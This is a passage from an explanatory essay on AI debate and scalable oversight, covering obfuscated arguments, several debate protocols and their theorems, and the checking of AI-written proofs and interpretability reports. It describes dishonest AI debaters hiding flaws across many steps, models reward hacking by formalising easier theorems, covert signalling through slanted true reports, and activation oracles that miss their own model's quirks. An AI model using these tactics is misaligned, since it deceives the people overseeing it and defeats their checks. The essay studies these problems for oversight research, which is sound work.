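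Knowing that every step is very reliable does not help much either. If 1,000 independent steps are each 99.9% likely to be correct, the chance that all of them are correct is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. For the whole argument to be 90% likely to be correct, each step would have to be about 99.99% likely to be correct. Human judges are unlikely to be that precise. In one of the honest physics trees, the judge often needed to be at least 99% confident about a single claim to favour the honest side, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable.

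The judge therefore has no good general policy for long arguments. Accepting them whenever nobody finds a flaw gives up soundness, since an obfuscated lie would win 98% of the time in the 20-check example. Rejecting them gives up completeness, because honest arguments can be just as long. Holding more debates doesn't solve this, since training would still reward the lie far more often than punish it.

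### What debaters with limited computing power can prove

The problem doesn't arise in the PSPACE and NEXP results because they assume debaters with unlimited computing power, who can always find the flaw. Barnes and Christiano had hoped that real models would make up for their limited computing power by representing problems cleverly, and that debate would let them unpack small parts of these representations for a judge. They came to see this as too optimistic.

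The problem also affects debates about counting, a task that Irving and colleagues had used to illustrate the power of debate. *Writeup* considers debaters who can count exactly in small ranges but only estimate in large ones. Suppose a liar overstates a total by eight and spreads the excess evenly over the two halves of the range, then over their halves, and so on. At each split, the honest debater has to guess which half to challenge. After 20 splits there are about a million small ranges, and only around eight of the liar's counts are likely to be wrong.

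Barnes and Christiano concluded that if the honest debater's computing power is limited, we can essentially trust only what that debater's own resources could verify. For debaters that run in polynomial time, this means problems in the class MA (Merlin–Arthur). Merlin, who may be lying, supplies a proof, and Arthur checks it in polynomial time. MA is like NP, except that the checker can make random choices, and theorists believe it is much smaller than PSPACE. The debaters must therefore be able to write out the complete argument. The argument could still be far too long for an unaided person to check, so debate remains useful, but it has to be small compared with the computation used in training.

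Much expert knowledge does not meet this condition. Experts are often justified in being 90% confident of something even though they couldn't, in any reasonable time, write an argument for it that a layperson could check step by step. They may be relying on a rule of thumb that has worked in many past cases. In principle, a model could defend such a rule by stating how well it worked on each half of its training data and inviting a challenge. But Barnes pointed out to Filan that an efficient model would not have kept a record of those results.

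The limit also applies to amplification, even though nobody in that scheme has to lie. A person might split a question into parts that look sensible but that the model can't answer. Its wrong answers then pass up the tree of subquestions and into the training of the next model. The argument, in outline, is that nobody can tell this tree from a good one without expanding all of it. Irving and colleagues had already noted that the two methods rest on similar assumptions, since amplification requires lying to be harder than questioning a lie. But the case that the limit applies is much less developed for amplification than for debate, and the human experiments tested only debate.

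### Can a judge recognise an obfuscated argument?

One possible sign of an obfuscated argument is that it doesn't match the debater's real reasons for believing the conclusion. But an honest argument can also fail to match, because the debater has to replace intuitions with explicit steps that a layperson can follow. Length isn't a reliable sign either, since one honest argument tree about physics had around 30 nodes when less than half of it was finished. Barnes and Christiano also noted that people have believed some incorrect proofs for years. The same worry now applies to long proofs and research written by AI.

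A reader of their post suggested holding a second debate about whether the first argument was obfuscated. An expert might find an argument suspicious, but only because solving many similar problems has taught them that a different approach is usually cleaner, and that intuition is also hard to defend in a debate. Barnes said that she might notice a needlessly messy argument in mechanics but would have no idea what a normal argument looks like in quantum physics. Another reader suggested making both sides write out their full arguments beforehand. This works only for arguments short enough to write down, so it can't solve problems beyond the complexity class MA.

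*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a 2024 post from the team behind doubly-efficient debate, explores a more promising test. In the factoring example, Alice divides the possible factors into many ranges and claims she can tell that each is empty. Her opponent Bob secretly picks two new primes, multiplies them and asks a fresh copy of Alice about the result. Bob knows the factors, so if the copy says that a range containing one of them is empty, he can prove that Alice lacks the ability she claimed.

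The test works only if Bob can make problems with known answers that Alice can't distinguish from the real ones, which is not always possible. A cryptographic hash function, for example, scrambles an input into an output that is practically impossible to reverse. Bob can make a solved example by choosing an input and computing its output, but if the problem is to find an input that gives a particular fixed output, he can't produce a solved example any more easily than Alice can. Alice could also say that she doesn't know. That would count against her only if Bob's problem were about as hard as the original, and the team had no useful way to make that comparison precise.

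Obfuscation may be possible only in certain recognisable circumstances, because the liar has to spread a small chance of error over many steps without contradicting earlier claims. One comment on the 2024 post suggests looking for those circumstances. Arguments about factoring are unusually easy to obfuscate because there is almost no partial progress between knowing nothing and finding a factor. Nobody has shown that ordinary questions in physics or policy have this property.

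### An old worry and a new observation

Barnes and Christiano credited Irving and others with raising the underlying difficulty several years earlier, when they noticed that the best play can require more computation than the debaters can do. The 2018 debate paper also describes a long simulation with random noise, in which a liar chooses the noise so that each step looks plausible but the final result is extremely unlikely. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* describes a related trick, in which a liar keeps making plausible claims that take a long time to refute, until the judge runs out of patience. Unlike in an obfuscated argument, the honest side knows what to refute but runs out of time.

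The new observation was that people debating in ordinary language could often create these situations, and the results were hard to tell from honest play. Creating them now looked like a general strategy that a model might learn, whereas before they had looked like an unrealistic assumption in a theorem.

Researchers tried to solve this problem. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warns that the honest opponent may do no better than guessing at random where the flaw is. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) calls the problem a major obstacle for earlier theory and proposes a protocol, one of several designed in response. This is clear evidence of influence, but much of that influence stayed within the debate programme, and Irving himself helped design one of the new protocols.

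Barnes and Christiano changed direction instead. Barnes told Filan that new debate rules had fixed ambiguity and evasion but could not fix obfuscated arguments, and that knowledge learned from patterns in data would need a completely different approach. By April 2021 she had stopped working on debate, and Christiano was developing methods for extracting models' internal knowledge.

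## Debate rules that an honest debater can afford to follow

The obfuscated arguments problem led debate theorists to ask whether the honest side can win without doing far more computation than the dishonest side. Between 2023 and 2026, overlapping groups of researchers published three sets of rules under which it can, provided the argument has the right form. The latest paper also proves that its rules can't be improved much without new assumptions about human judgement.

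### Human judgement as a black box

Doubly-efficient debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues introduced in 2023, treats human judgement as an oracle. In complexity theory, an oracle is a black box that answers any yes-or-no question in one step. A task is a set of instructions, M, some of which require a judgement from the oracle. The debaters predict the oracle's answers from what they have learned about people, and only the judge consults real people. The human time required is therefore measured by the number of questions the judge asks.

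The black box is also why debate needs two debaters. The theorem IP = PSPACE shows that a fast verifier can check any PSPACE computation by questioning a single untrusted prover. But the verifier needs an exact definition of the computation, and the theorem fails when some steps consult a black box. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) explains why a single prover isn't enough in general. If a result depends on every one of many unpredictable answers from the black box, the verifier has to check them all. With two debaters, one can point to a wrong answer the other has given, and the verifier only has to check that one.

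### Writing out the whole argument

In the simplest version of doubly-efficient debate, Alice writes out every step of M, and Bob, who disputes her answer, points to one step he says is wrong. The judge looks only at that step, asks people at most one question, and rules for Alice if the step is correct.

If M takes T steps and each question to the oracle is l bits long, an honest debater needs O(T log T) time and the judge needs O(l log T), where O gives the growth rate up to constant factors. The number of human judgements does not depend on T. The honest side wins even against an opponent with unlimited computing power, because more computation cannot make a wrong step correct.

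Real raters disagree, so a second version of the rules allows for uncertain judgements. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a review of research on whether caffeine helps students learn, which must exclude studies with clear methodological flaws. Alice reports a 3/4 probability that a human rater would find such a flaw in a particular study. If Bob objects, the judge asks many raters, and Alice wins if the share who see the flaw is close enough to 3/4. If Bob accepts her estimate, the two debaters jointly generate a random number that decides whether the study stays in the review, so neither can control the outcome.

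This version assumes that small errors don't add up to a large one. A computation M is K-Lipschitz if changing the probabilities of the oracle's answers by at most δ changes the probability of M's final answer by less than Kδ. If M is K-Lipschitz, an honest debater needs O(K²T log T) time and the judge needs O(K²) human judgements. The judge accepts a true claim with probability at least 3/5 and a false one with probability at most 2/5. Every computation is K-Lipschitz for some K proportional to T, but the rules save human effort only when K is far smaller than √T.

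A constant number of judgements can still be very large. Even for K = 1, the published rules have the judge collect about 20 million judgements on the disputed step. This figure is not a forecast of the work needed in practice, because the theorem is about how the work grows, and a version that the team checked in the proof language Lean uses different constants.

Debaters also have some freedom in what they report, even when the verdict is correct. For K = 1, Alice's reported probabilities can be off by about 1/600 before the judge rules against her. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, show that she can tilt her reports within such a margin to convey information the judge never asked for. Each tilt conveys very little, but the total can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. They propose having Bob test for a persistent tilt over many rounds, which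 limits this signalling but gives the judge more work.

### Steps that people can judge and steps that only models can

A more basic limit of doubly-efficient debate is that Alice must write out an argument in which a person could judge every step. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* contrasts this human-judgeable computation with AI-judgeable computation, in which a model may use a learned rule of thumb to answer in one step what a person could confirm only through many. According to a widely held thesis about computation, the human version is longer by at most a polynomial factor, but that can still be far too long in practice. For some rules of thumb, the full justification might be as long as all of the model's training data.

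Suppose a model's argument has 1,000 steps and a person would need another 1,000 steps to justify each one. Doubly-efficient debate requires Alice to write out a million steps. A two-level debate appears to need only 2,000. Alice writes her 1,000 steps, Bob picks one, Alice expands only that one into 1,000 more, and Bob picks again. Further levels would save even more.

The saving depends on Bob knowing which step to pick. If Alice's argument is obfuscated, he doesn't know and has to expand all 1,000 steps. Doubly-efficient debate avoids obfuscation by not zooming in this way. Brown-Cohen and colleagues later compared this approach to requiring a programmer to document every piece of code so thoroughly that the documentation answers any plausible criticism.

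### Putting probabilities on the subclaims

Prover-estimator debate, which appeared in June 2025, brings back zooming in by giving Bob an easier job. He no longer has to find the false subclaim and only has to estimate how likely each one is. In the version that Brown-Cohen and colleagues revised in July 2026, Alice answers the question and Bob gives a probability for the answer. Each round then goes as follows:

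1. Alice says whether Bob's estimate for the current claim is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into q subclaims.
2. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they depend on one another.
3. The rules work out what those probabilities imply about the current claim. If the result differs from Bob's earlier estimate in the direction Alice named, she gains in proportion to the difference. If it differs in the other direction, she loses.
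4. Alice picks one subclaim, which becomes the current claim.

In the last round, a human judgement replaces Bob's probabilities. Bob's reward is always the negative of Alice's. The stakes rise each round, so Alice makes up for any earlier losses if she catches Bob late.

Suppose Alice lies and splits her claim into ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither debater can tell which. Bob gives each a 90% chance of being true. Alice then has to pick one and show that his estimate is wrong. She will probably pick a true one, for which he is off by only ten percentage points. If she hides the flaw among ten subclaims again, his error shrinks to about one point. She therefore gains very little by hiding a flaw that she can't find herself.

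An honest Alice faces the opposite danger. Suppose all ten subclaims are true and her conclusion depends on every one of them. Bob can say that exactly one is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one. He then gives each subclaim a 90% chance of being true, which is only ten percentage points too low, but his claim implies that her conclusion is certainly false.

The theorem therefore requires her argument to be stable. A step of the argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε, however the errors are combined. A conclusion that needs all ten subclaims has ρ = 10. For an argument with d levels, the theorem has two parts:

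- **Completeness:** if Alice can answer every subclaim correctly and her argument is ρ-stable, her expected reward is at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹, whatever Bob does.
- **Soundness:** for every strategy Alice might use, there is a strategy for Bob that holds her expected reward to at most P(Alice's answer is correct)/ρᵈ⁺¹ + η.

Here η is a margin that shrinks as Bob gets more computing power. Soundness doesn't require stability, so an unstable argument may make an honest Alice lose the debate but doesn't help a liar. Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, described stability as necessary for usefulness but not for safety. They also reported a proof that, under the definition of stability they used then, stable arguments exist whenever enough independent pieces of evidence support the basic claims.

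This game has a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which one player commits to a strategy and the other responds to it. Bob's winning strategy depends on Alice's, so the proof can construct it only after hers is fixed. Nobody can carry out that construction in practice, because it uses the true answers at every stage. It shows that a reasonably small program for Bob exists, but training would have to find it. The bound on the program's size also contains the factor 2³ᑫ, where q is the number of subclaims each claim is split into. This factor is about a billion for ten subclaims, so each claim must be split into only a few.

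The result also holds only on average over many questions, so it doesn't guarantee the right outcome on any particular one. And it requires Bob to be able to draw on whatever Alice knows. When a reader asked what happens if Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob doesn't, Irving replied that the theory treats them as the same or similar models. He expected a much stronger Alice to find arguments that Bob could not defend against.

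The main theorem in the original preprint was wrong. It defined stability using the probability of each subclaim given the others, whereas the corrected version uses each subclaim's overall probability. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed the mistake, then worked with Brown-Cohen on a replacement protocol.

### Sixty-six papers out of 99

The replacement, published in October 2026 in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, covers the same class of stable arguments with simpler rules. The paper's example is an AI agent that does social science research. Alice defends one of the agent's statistical assumptions by claiming that most of the relevant published papers support it.

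Suppose Alice says that 66 of 99 papers support the assumption. If most of the papers don't support it, at most 49 do, so at least 17 of her 66 claims are false. If Bob checks one of the 66 at random, he has at least a 17/66 chance, or about one in four, of finding a false claim. Ten independent picks would catch her about 95% of the time.

If Alice instead says that 50 of the 99 papers support her, a single mistake overturns the majority. Checking one of those 50 at random may have only a 1 in 50 chance of finding the mistake, and ten checks would find it only about 18% of the time. The rules let Bob win immediately, without searching for the mistake, if he shows that her claim is too sensitive to small errors.

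The rules measure this with a quantity called fractional block sensitivity, which theorists had already studied in other work on how many queries an algorithm needs. A sensitive block is a set of subclaims whose answers, if all reversed, would reverse the conclusion. Give each subclaim i a weight tᵢ of zero or more, so that the weights in every sensitive block B add up to at least 1. Fractional block sensitivity is the smallest total weight that achieves this:

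ρ = min Σᵢ tᵢ, where Σ_{i∈B} tᵢ ≥ 1 for every sensitive block B.

With 66 supporting papers, any sensitive block must include at least 17 of them, so a weight of 1/17 on each is enough and ρ is 66/17, or just under 4. With 50 supporting papers, each one is a sensitive block by itself, so each needs a weight of 1 and ρ is 50. Bob can also use the weights to choose a subclaim. If he picks subclaim i with probability tᵢ/ρ, he picks a false one with probability at least 1/ρ whenever the conclusion is false. Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that a step is ρ-stable exactly when its fractional block sensitivity is at most ρ, so the two protocols require the same thing of an honest argument.

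Alice must then defend the subclaim that Bob picked by splitting it in turn, and after d levels a person judges whatever is left. If her original answer was correct and she can keep every split within the limit, she always wins. If it was wrong, then whatever she does,

P(Alice loses) ≥ 1/ρᵈ.

With ρ = 4 and three levels, a single debate catches a false answer with probability at least 1/64, so about 150 debates catch it 90% of the time. The full tree has 99³ branches, or about 970,000. In general, the number of debates needed grows like ρᵈ instead of qᵈ. This is still exponential in the number of levels, and with ρ = 4 and ten levels it passes a million. When a conclusion needs every subclaim to be true, as in a mathematical proof, ρ equals q, so there is no reduction.

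The 2026 rules make honesty a dominant strategy, meaning the best choice whatever the opponent does. Bob only has to understand how Alice's conclusion depends on her subclaims. He doesn't need to predict how she plays or even know which subclaims are true. The guarantee holds for every question, not just on average. The paper argues that training towards a dominant strategy is more stable and tractable than training towards a Stackelberg equilibrium, but it reports no training experiments.

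### A limit on all rules of this type

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* also proves that the cost of ρᵈ is close to the best possible. The proof gives the judge every advantage. The judge sees the whole tree of subclaims, has an honest Bob as an assistant and can question Alice freely. Suppose every split in the tree has a sensitivity of at least ρ and the questions at the bottom are all different. To be wrong with probability at most ε, the judge and Bob must still consult the oracle at least

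(1 − 2ε)ρᵈ

times. This counts Bob's own predictions of human answers as well as the questions that the judge puts to people. For ρ = 4, three levels and a 10% error rate, they need at least 52.

The proof shows that however the judge and Bob choose their questions, there is some sensitive block they rarely ask about. If people's answers changed only inside that block, the correct conclusion would be reversed, but the judge and Bob would usually see exactly what they saw before.

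Better rules would therefore have to assume more about human judgement than that it answers questions. The proof of IP = PSPACE relies on using the definition of the computation rather than treating it as a black box. The paper argues that this is implausible for human judgement, since it would amount to reading the code that people run on.

A weaker assumption about the oracle might be enough. Chen and colleagues show that if the oracle is a low-degree polynomial, a single prover with limited computing power can convince a judge who consults the oracle only once. The values of such a function are so tightly linked that a false claim about one implies false claims about many others. A database can be converted into this form, but there is no comparable way to convert a person's judgement.

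### Barnes's objection

In a comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Barnes praised the technical work on prover-estimator debate but said it should not substantially change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. She also found the paper's title, with its promise to avoid obfuscation, a bit misleading, but the 2026 revision kept it.

Jacob Pfau, who had written with Irving on a related problem, asked Barnes why. If obfuscation can now make honest arguments fail but can't make false ones succeed, he thought most people who knew about the problem should consider that significant news. Barnes replied that she had always seen obfuscation as a problem of completeness, since a judge can get soundness just by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated. She did not think the new protocol solved the examples in her 2020 post.

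The honest debater's two-step proof in the RSA-2048 example shows what she meant. Both steps must be true, so ρ and q are both 2, and if every later split is like this one, the new rules save no work compared with checking the whole tree. The October 2026 protocol covers the same class of arguments, so the objection applies to it too. But Pfau's point still matters for training, because a model can learn less from debate if the rules reject good arguments, and it is rewarded for lying if they accept bad ones.

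Whether the theory helps in practice depends on how often true answers have short, stable honest arguments. Barnes thought this might be common, because her honest debaters might have done better with more independent lines of evidence, and obfuscated arguments might be harder to construct than she had supposed. But she also cited Christiano's example of a model that learns to translate without seeing translated text. Such a model may translate a sentence correctly without having any compact argument that the translation is right.

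Irving agreed with her, and said that later experiments had been too small to detect obfuscation. Pfau suggested testing debaters on whether a textbook uses theorem Y to prove theorem X, when the debaters can see the proof and the judge can't. A dishonest debater could present a different but correct proof. The honest one would then have to argue about which proof is more natural, and it is unclear what would count as independent evidence for that. Barnes wanted experiments with well-trained judges who engage deeply. She also wanted researchers to ask whether debate gives the right answer very reliably, rather than whether it beats a baseline by a significant margin.

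### Debaters who must learn what the judge accepts

All three protocols assume that the debaters know, or can predict, how the judge will decide. In November 2026, Lechner and colleagues dropped that assumption. In their model, a proposer answers a series of T questions and a responder challenges each answer. After each debate, the debaters learn the verdict but never the true answer. The measure of success is how many of the proposer's answers are wrong.

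Rewarding the debaters for winning can fail badly in this setting. In one example, they debate the same yes-or-no question every round, and the proposer can choose between two arguments. The first convinces the judge of the truth whatever the responder says, and the second leads the judge to adopt the responder's view. A responder facing a perfect proposer loses every round, so all its strategies, including always agreeing, are equally good when judged by worst-case losses. There is a one in four chance that the proposer starts with the wrong answer and the second argument. If it does, a responder that always agrees lets it win every debate with the wrong answer.

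The remedy is to score the responder on regret, which here means only the losses that some responder could have avoided. A responder scored this way challenges every answer, and the expected number of wrong answers falls from at least T/4 to at most 1.5.

Even with this remedy, competing debaters can do much worse than cooperating ones. In another example, the debaters know the right answer to every question except one. For each of the others, they don't know which of two arguments the judge will accept, and past verdicts give no clue. A proposer that has to win debates can't avoid losing half of them in the worst case. It loses no more than half if it guesses at random on the remaining question, so that strategy still counts as optimal, even if the question keeps coming up and the proposer gets it wrong half the time. Cooperating debaters don't care about losing, so they give the answers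 they know, learn the remaining one from a single verdict and make at most one mistake.

Lechner and colleagues conclude that training with cooperating models deserves more attention. The example shows that opposition isn't always the best way to learn from a judge. But their cooperating debaters share the goal of giving correct answers, and debate was meant for models that may not have that goal.

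Each mistake by the judge can also cause many mistakes by the learner. Let d now stand for the number of mistakes that the best deterministic learner makes in the worst case when the judge never errs. Lechner and colleagues construct problems where k wrong verdicts force every learner to make on the order of dk mistakes, even if the debaters cooperate. If d is 20, ten wrong verdicts could lead to something like 200 wrong answers. They also give a randomised method that makes at most 16kd mistakes on average, so a learner need not do much worse than dk. In ordinary online learning, where all but k of the labels the learner sees are correct, its error rate eventually approaches the rate of bad labels, but in debate it may never do so.

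These are worst cases, and real judges may be more forgiving. But the protocols don't protect against people being consistently wrong in the same direction. In the discussion of Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Irving described debate as a faster way to get the result that people would reach by checking every branch. If systematic bias would make that full check wrong, debate can reproduce the error.

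### What researchers outside the debate programme took up

The clearest case of this theory influencing other research is *How to Avoid Debate*, by three MIT researchers, none of whom had worked on the protocols described above. They try to do without debate, objecting that it needs two models of equal ability, properly motivated to compete, one of which tells the truth. But they kept much of the 2023 framework, including the efficient prover, the even more efficient verifier, the example of a long legal contract and the requirement that proofs work with a black box. They cite the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team for the view that an interactive proof is irrelevant to AI safety unless it meets that last requirement. This is the middle grade of evidence for influence.

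Chen and colleagues' main positive result also relies on a form of stability. If a computation's output stays the same when up to a fraction ε of the oracle's answers are wrong, a single prover can convince a judge who asks roughly 1/ε questions. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* shows that this condition is a special case of low fractional block sensitivity. Chen and colleagues defend the condition on the grounds that human answers are unreliable, and the debate theorists defend stability the same way. The two groups may have reached the idea independently.

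The link to *Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) is looser. The paper builds a common framework for games in which a weak but trusted neural network (the verifier) questions stronger, untrusted ones (the provers), and tests it on a graph puzzle and on checking code. It compares seven protocols, including debate. It cites the 2023 protocol as work in the same spirit, but its framework generalises prover-verifier games, a separate 2021 proposal for training models to give checkable answers. Unlike the debate theorists, Hammond and Adam-Day let the verifier learn from labelled examples how to question the provers. Debate gave them a protocol to compare with and generalise, but they would probably have had a project without it.

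Debate theory has also produced a new question for complexity theory. *Debate is efficient with your time* measures a debate by how many bits the judge must read. If a circuit of s logic gates can compute the answer, log₂ s + 3 bits are enough, or about 23 for a million gates, though the theorem again allows the debaters unlimited computing power. A proof that the judge must read at least log₂ n + 6 bits for some NP problem with n input bits would therefore also prove that the problem needs a circuit of at least 8n gates. The paper proves no new circuit bound, and the best such bound it could cite was about 5n. Brown-Cohen and Irving co-wrote the paper, so the question has so far come from inside the debate programme.

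## Checking proofs, explanations and research written by AI

Barnes and Christiano feared that debaters would learn to produce obfuscated arguments, which contain a flaw that nobody can locate. AI systems now write long arguments outside debate, where readers have no opponent to attack the weak step for them. They prove open problems in mathematics, explain what other models are doing and write safety research. The danger of a hidden flaw varies widely across this work and is lowest in formal proofs, even though they are among the longest and most technical of these arguments.

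### Why an obfuscated proof fails in Lean

Lean is a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. A person or model first writes the theorem as a formal statement. The proof must derive that statement from axioms and earlier theorems, using a small, fixed set of rules. A small program called the kernel checks every step and rejects the proof if any step breaks a rule. The writer can leave a placeholder for a missing argument, but Lean flags it.

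Splitting an argument into many claims doesn't hide a flaw in Lean. After ten rounds of splitting each claim in two, a liar has one false claim among 1,024, and a judge who makes a few spot checks will probably miss it. Lean requires a proof of every claim and checks them all, so nobody needs to know which one is false. The liar can't prove the false claim unless Lean's own rules are inconsistent.

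Doubly-efficient debate avoids obfuscation in a similar way, by making Alice write out every step, but some of her steps need human judgement, unlike those of a formal proof. Most published mathematics is not formal, however, because mathematicians write in prose and leave out steps they expect experts to fill in.

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published proofs for 372 problems in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, some with Lean versions and some without. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) counted complete Lean proofs for 42% of the problems. One of the results with a Lean version was the Unique Games Conjecture. Scott Aaronson explained that month in *The Mathocalypse* that the conjecture implies that, for many optimisation problems, even slightly beating the standard approximations is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NP. Readers still have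 to look for mistakes in the proofs without a Lean version by reading them. Within four days, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and 14 others had needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues consider normal in frontier mathematics.

### Did the model prove the right theorem?

Lean can confirm that a proof establishes its formal statement, but it cannot check whether that statement matches what mathematicians meant. A small error in the formal statement can turn a famous problem into a trivial one.

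One example is the Jacobian conjecture, which concerns maps that use polynomials to turn a list of numbers into another list of the same length. The Jacobian determinant, calculated from the map's derivatives, measures how much the map stretches volume near each point. According to the conjecture, if this determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, a second polynomial map can undo the first. The conjecture applies only to number systems of characteristic zero, where adding 1 to itself never gives 0. If someone left this condition out of the formal statement, a one-line counterexample would disprove it. In arithmetic modulo 5, where 5 counts as 0, the polynomial x − x⁵ has the derivative 1 − 5x⁴ = 1, but it sends both 0 and 1 to 0, so nothing can undo it. Lean would accept this disproof of the misstated conjecture, even though it has no bearing on the real one.

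On 10 October, Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet confirmed that OpenAI's formal statements matched the original problems. Somebody has to read each statement and the definitions it uses, which is much less work than reading the proofs. The Jacobian conjecture is one of the easier cases, because its formal statement uses little more than polynomials and derivatives. A formal version of Unique Games also has to define NP-hardness, and a mistake in a definition like that is easier to overlook.

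A second formal version by different people helps because two teams are less likely to make the same mistake. On 20 July 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic and Harvard, announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, crediting Anthropic's model Claude Fable with work that led to it. Checks in the proof assistant Lean appeared the same day. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, then checked the counterexample independently in another proof assistant, Isabelle. This included proving that the entries in their formal determinant were the right ones.

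AI systems increasingly write the formal versions too. Quanta Magazine's column *Transformation* reported in November 2026 that this ability, known as autoformalisation, is changing mathematics. If the same model writes both the statement and the proof, and is rewarded when Lean accepts the proof, it could learn to state an easier problem than the one it was given. This would be ordinary reward hacking, and a mathematician would know to check the formal statement for it.

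### Correct proofs that nobody understands

On 18 October 2026, OpenAI's models found a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. A Lean version followed a day later. But when OpenAI published the result on 26 October, in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, it called its manuscripts "a form of raw research data" and asked outside experts to organise groups to understand them.

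Those groups are dealing with poor understanding, which is easy to confuse with hidden error. A hidden error means the conclusion may be false, whereas people who poorly understand a sound argument have a true conclusion but can't say why it's true, so they can't easily adapt the ideas to another problem or tell how far the result extends. More checking doesn't give mathematicians the idea behind a proof, and a clear argument can still be wrong. For example, Barnes could follow every step of her argument about the two water pipes but couldn't find the mistake.

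The Jacobian counterexample shows how far apart checking and understanding can be. The novelist Greg Egan (2026) posted the whole map on the day of the announcement. It sends (x, y, z) to these three numbers:

- y²(3xy + 4)(xy + 1) + z(xy + 1)³
- 3xy²(3xy + 4) + 3xz(xy + 1)² + y
- 2x − x³z − 3x²y

The map's Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere, but the map sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) to the same point, (−1/4, 0, 0), so it has no inverse. A patient student could check all of this by hand.

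The formulas don't show where they came from. The mathematician Terence Tao discussed them in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, a post of about 2,400 words published on his blog, What's new, on 21 July. He noted that the example is extremely quick to verify and that a brute-force search would be highly unlikely to find it. Tao was trying to make sense of a result that mathematicians already knew to be true.

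Poor understanding of a proof could matter more in AI safety than in pure mathematics, because people have to decide whether the theorem applies to a real system. For example, Lean could verify a proof that prover-estimator debate works for stable arguments, but it couldn't verify that an AI system's arguments about a new drug are stable.

Proof checkers predate debate research, so mathematicians did not get them from it. The first ones date from the late 1960s, and Lean dates from 2013, five years before the debate paper. If anything, proof checking influenced debate research, since debate researchers used Lean to check a version of their own theorem on doubly-efficient debate.

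### Explanations made entirely of true statements

Someone who can't follow an argument may ask for an explanation, which can mislead them even if every sentence in it is true. Holland and colleagues give the example of a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. Suppose it is unsafe, and the debater arguing this also wants the judge to blame neglected maintenance. The debater can pick evidence of danger that hints at poor upkeep and leave out equally good evidence that doesn't. The judge then reaches the right verdict but also comes to believe something about the cause that nobody stated or tested.

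In the simplest mathematical example, a program searches a long list for any marked entry, picking places at random and returning the first marked entry it finds. The list comes in two versions with the same number of marked entries. The second half contains a quarter of them in version A and three quarters in version B. The program's answer is always correct, but an observer who sees an entry from the second half should consider version B three times as likely as version A. After 11 searches of the same list, guessing the version from the half that produced more of the answers is right about 97% of the time. If the program can also choose which half to search more often, it can send a message of its own while still giving only correct answers.

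Neither a debate opponent nor a proof checker would find a false step here. Adding more honest steps gives the debater more choices to make. Holland and colleagues say that even their test for a persistent tilt doesn't make the transcript safe in general. Their evidence is mathematical, but they cite *Lying with Truths* (Hu and colleagues, 2026) as a sign that language models can manipulate beliefs without lying directly.

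This work clearly draws on debate. Holland and colleagues, at Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, built their example on the rules of doubly-efficient debate. Their question also makes most sense as a response to debate theory, which offers guarantees of correct verdicts but covers little about what else the judge comes to believe. This is middle-grade evidence of influence, and it comes from outside the original group.

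Even when a model's answer is correct, its explanation may not describe how the model reached it. In *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) therefore suggest checking what an explanation says and ignoring whether it describes the model's real reasoning. For example, an organiser who is told that a conference schedule has no clashes can pick requirements at random and check them against the records.

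How well this works depends on how often a single check exposes an error. If one of 20 requirements is violated, the organiser needs 59 random checks to bring the chance of missing it below 5%, so checking all 20 would be quicker. The organiser can also make mistakes. If they carry out each check correctly 99% of the time, they have only about a 55% chance of completing 59 checks without a mistake, and any mistake could lead them to reject a good schedule.

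Some mathematical claims are much easier to test. Freivalds' check, for example, tests a claimed product of two large matrices by multiplying both sides by a random vector and comparing the results. Multiplying by the vector mixes the entries together, so even a single error can change the result. A wrong product passes at most half the time, so five independent checks reduce the chance of missing it to about 3% at most. Nobody has an equivalent check for ordinary explanations in words.

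Zhang and colleagues cite both 2018 papers and doubly-efficient debate, as well as Ought's film-review experiments, which they treat as a warning that people's judgements of single steps vary widely. But they took their basic design from interactive proofs, a theory from the 1980s that debate also draws on, and might well have written much the same paper without debate.

### Explanations of what happens inside a model

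Omissions are harder to notice when an explanation is about a model's internals, because readers have little other knowledge to compare it with. Such explanations can come from an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's internal activity. A developer might test an oracle by checking whether its answers reveal a model's known quirks.

In August 2026 Raffaello Fornasiere and colleagues showed how such a test can mislead. According to MINT Research's newsletter *Alignment and Control* (2026), they trained an oracle from each of several models with a built-in fixation on either Italian food or military submarines. Each oracle detected the other fixation but under-detected its own. The same pattern appeared with twenty further models, each of which had a secret word.

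A developer who had tried the Italian-food oracle only on the submarine model would have concluded that it worked. The oracle fails in the case that matters most, since a developer may want to build it from the model under suspicion. Reading its reports more carefully wouldn't reveal the omission, because everything in them could be accurate. Someone has to think of testing for the missing item. Random tests are a poor substitute. If a model misbehaves on one prompt in a million, 1,000 random prompts have about a 0.1% chance of including one that triggers the misbehavior.

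As with an obfuscated argument, the reader sees the same thing whether or not something is wrong, but the report contains no false step to find. MINT Research traces the experiment to earlier work on activation oracles rather than to debate, so Fornasiere and colleagues seem to have developed their concern independently.

### Research with and without a score

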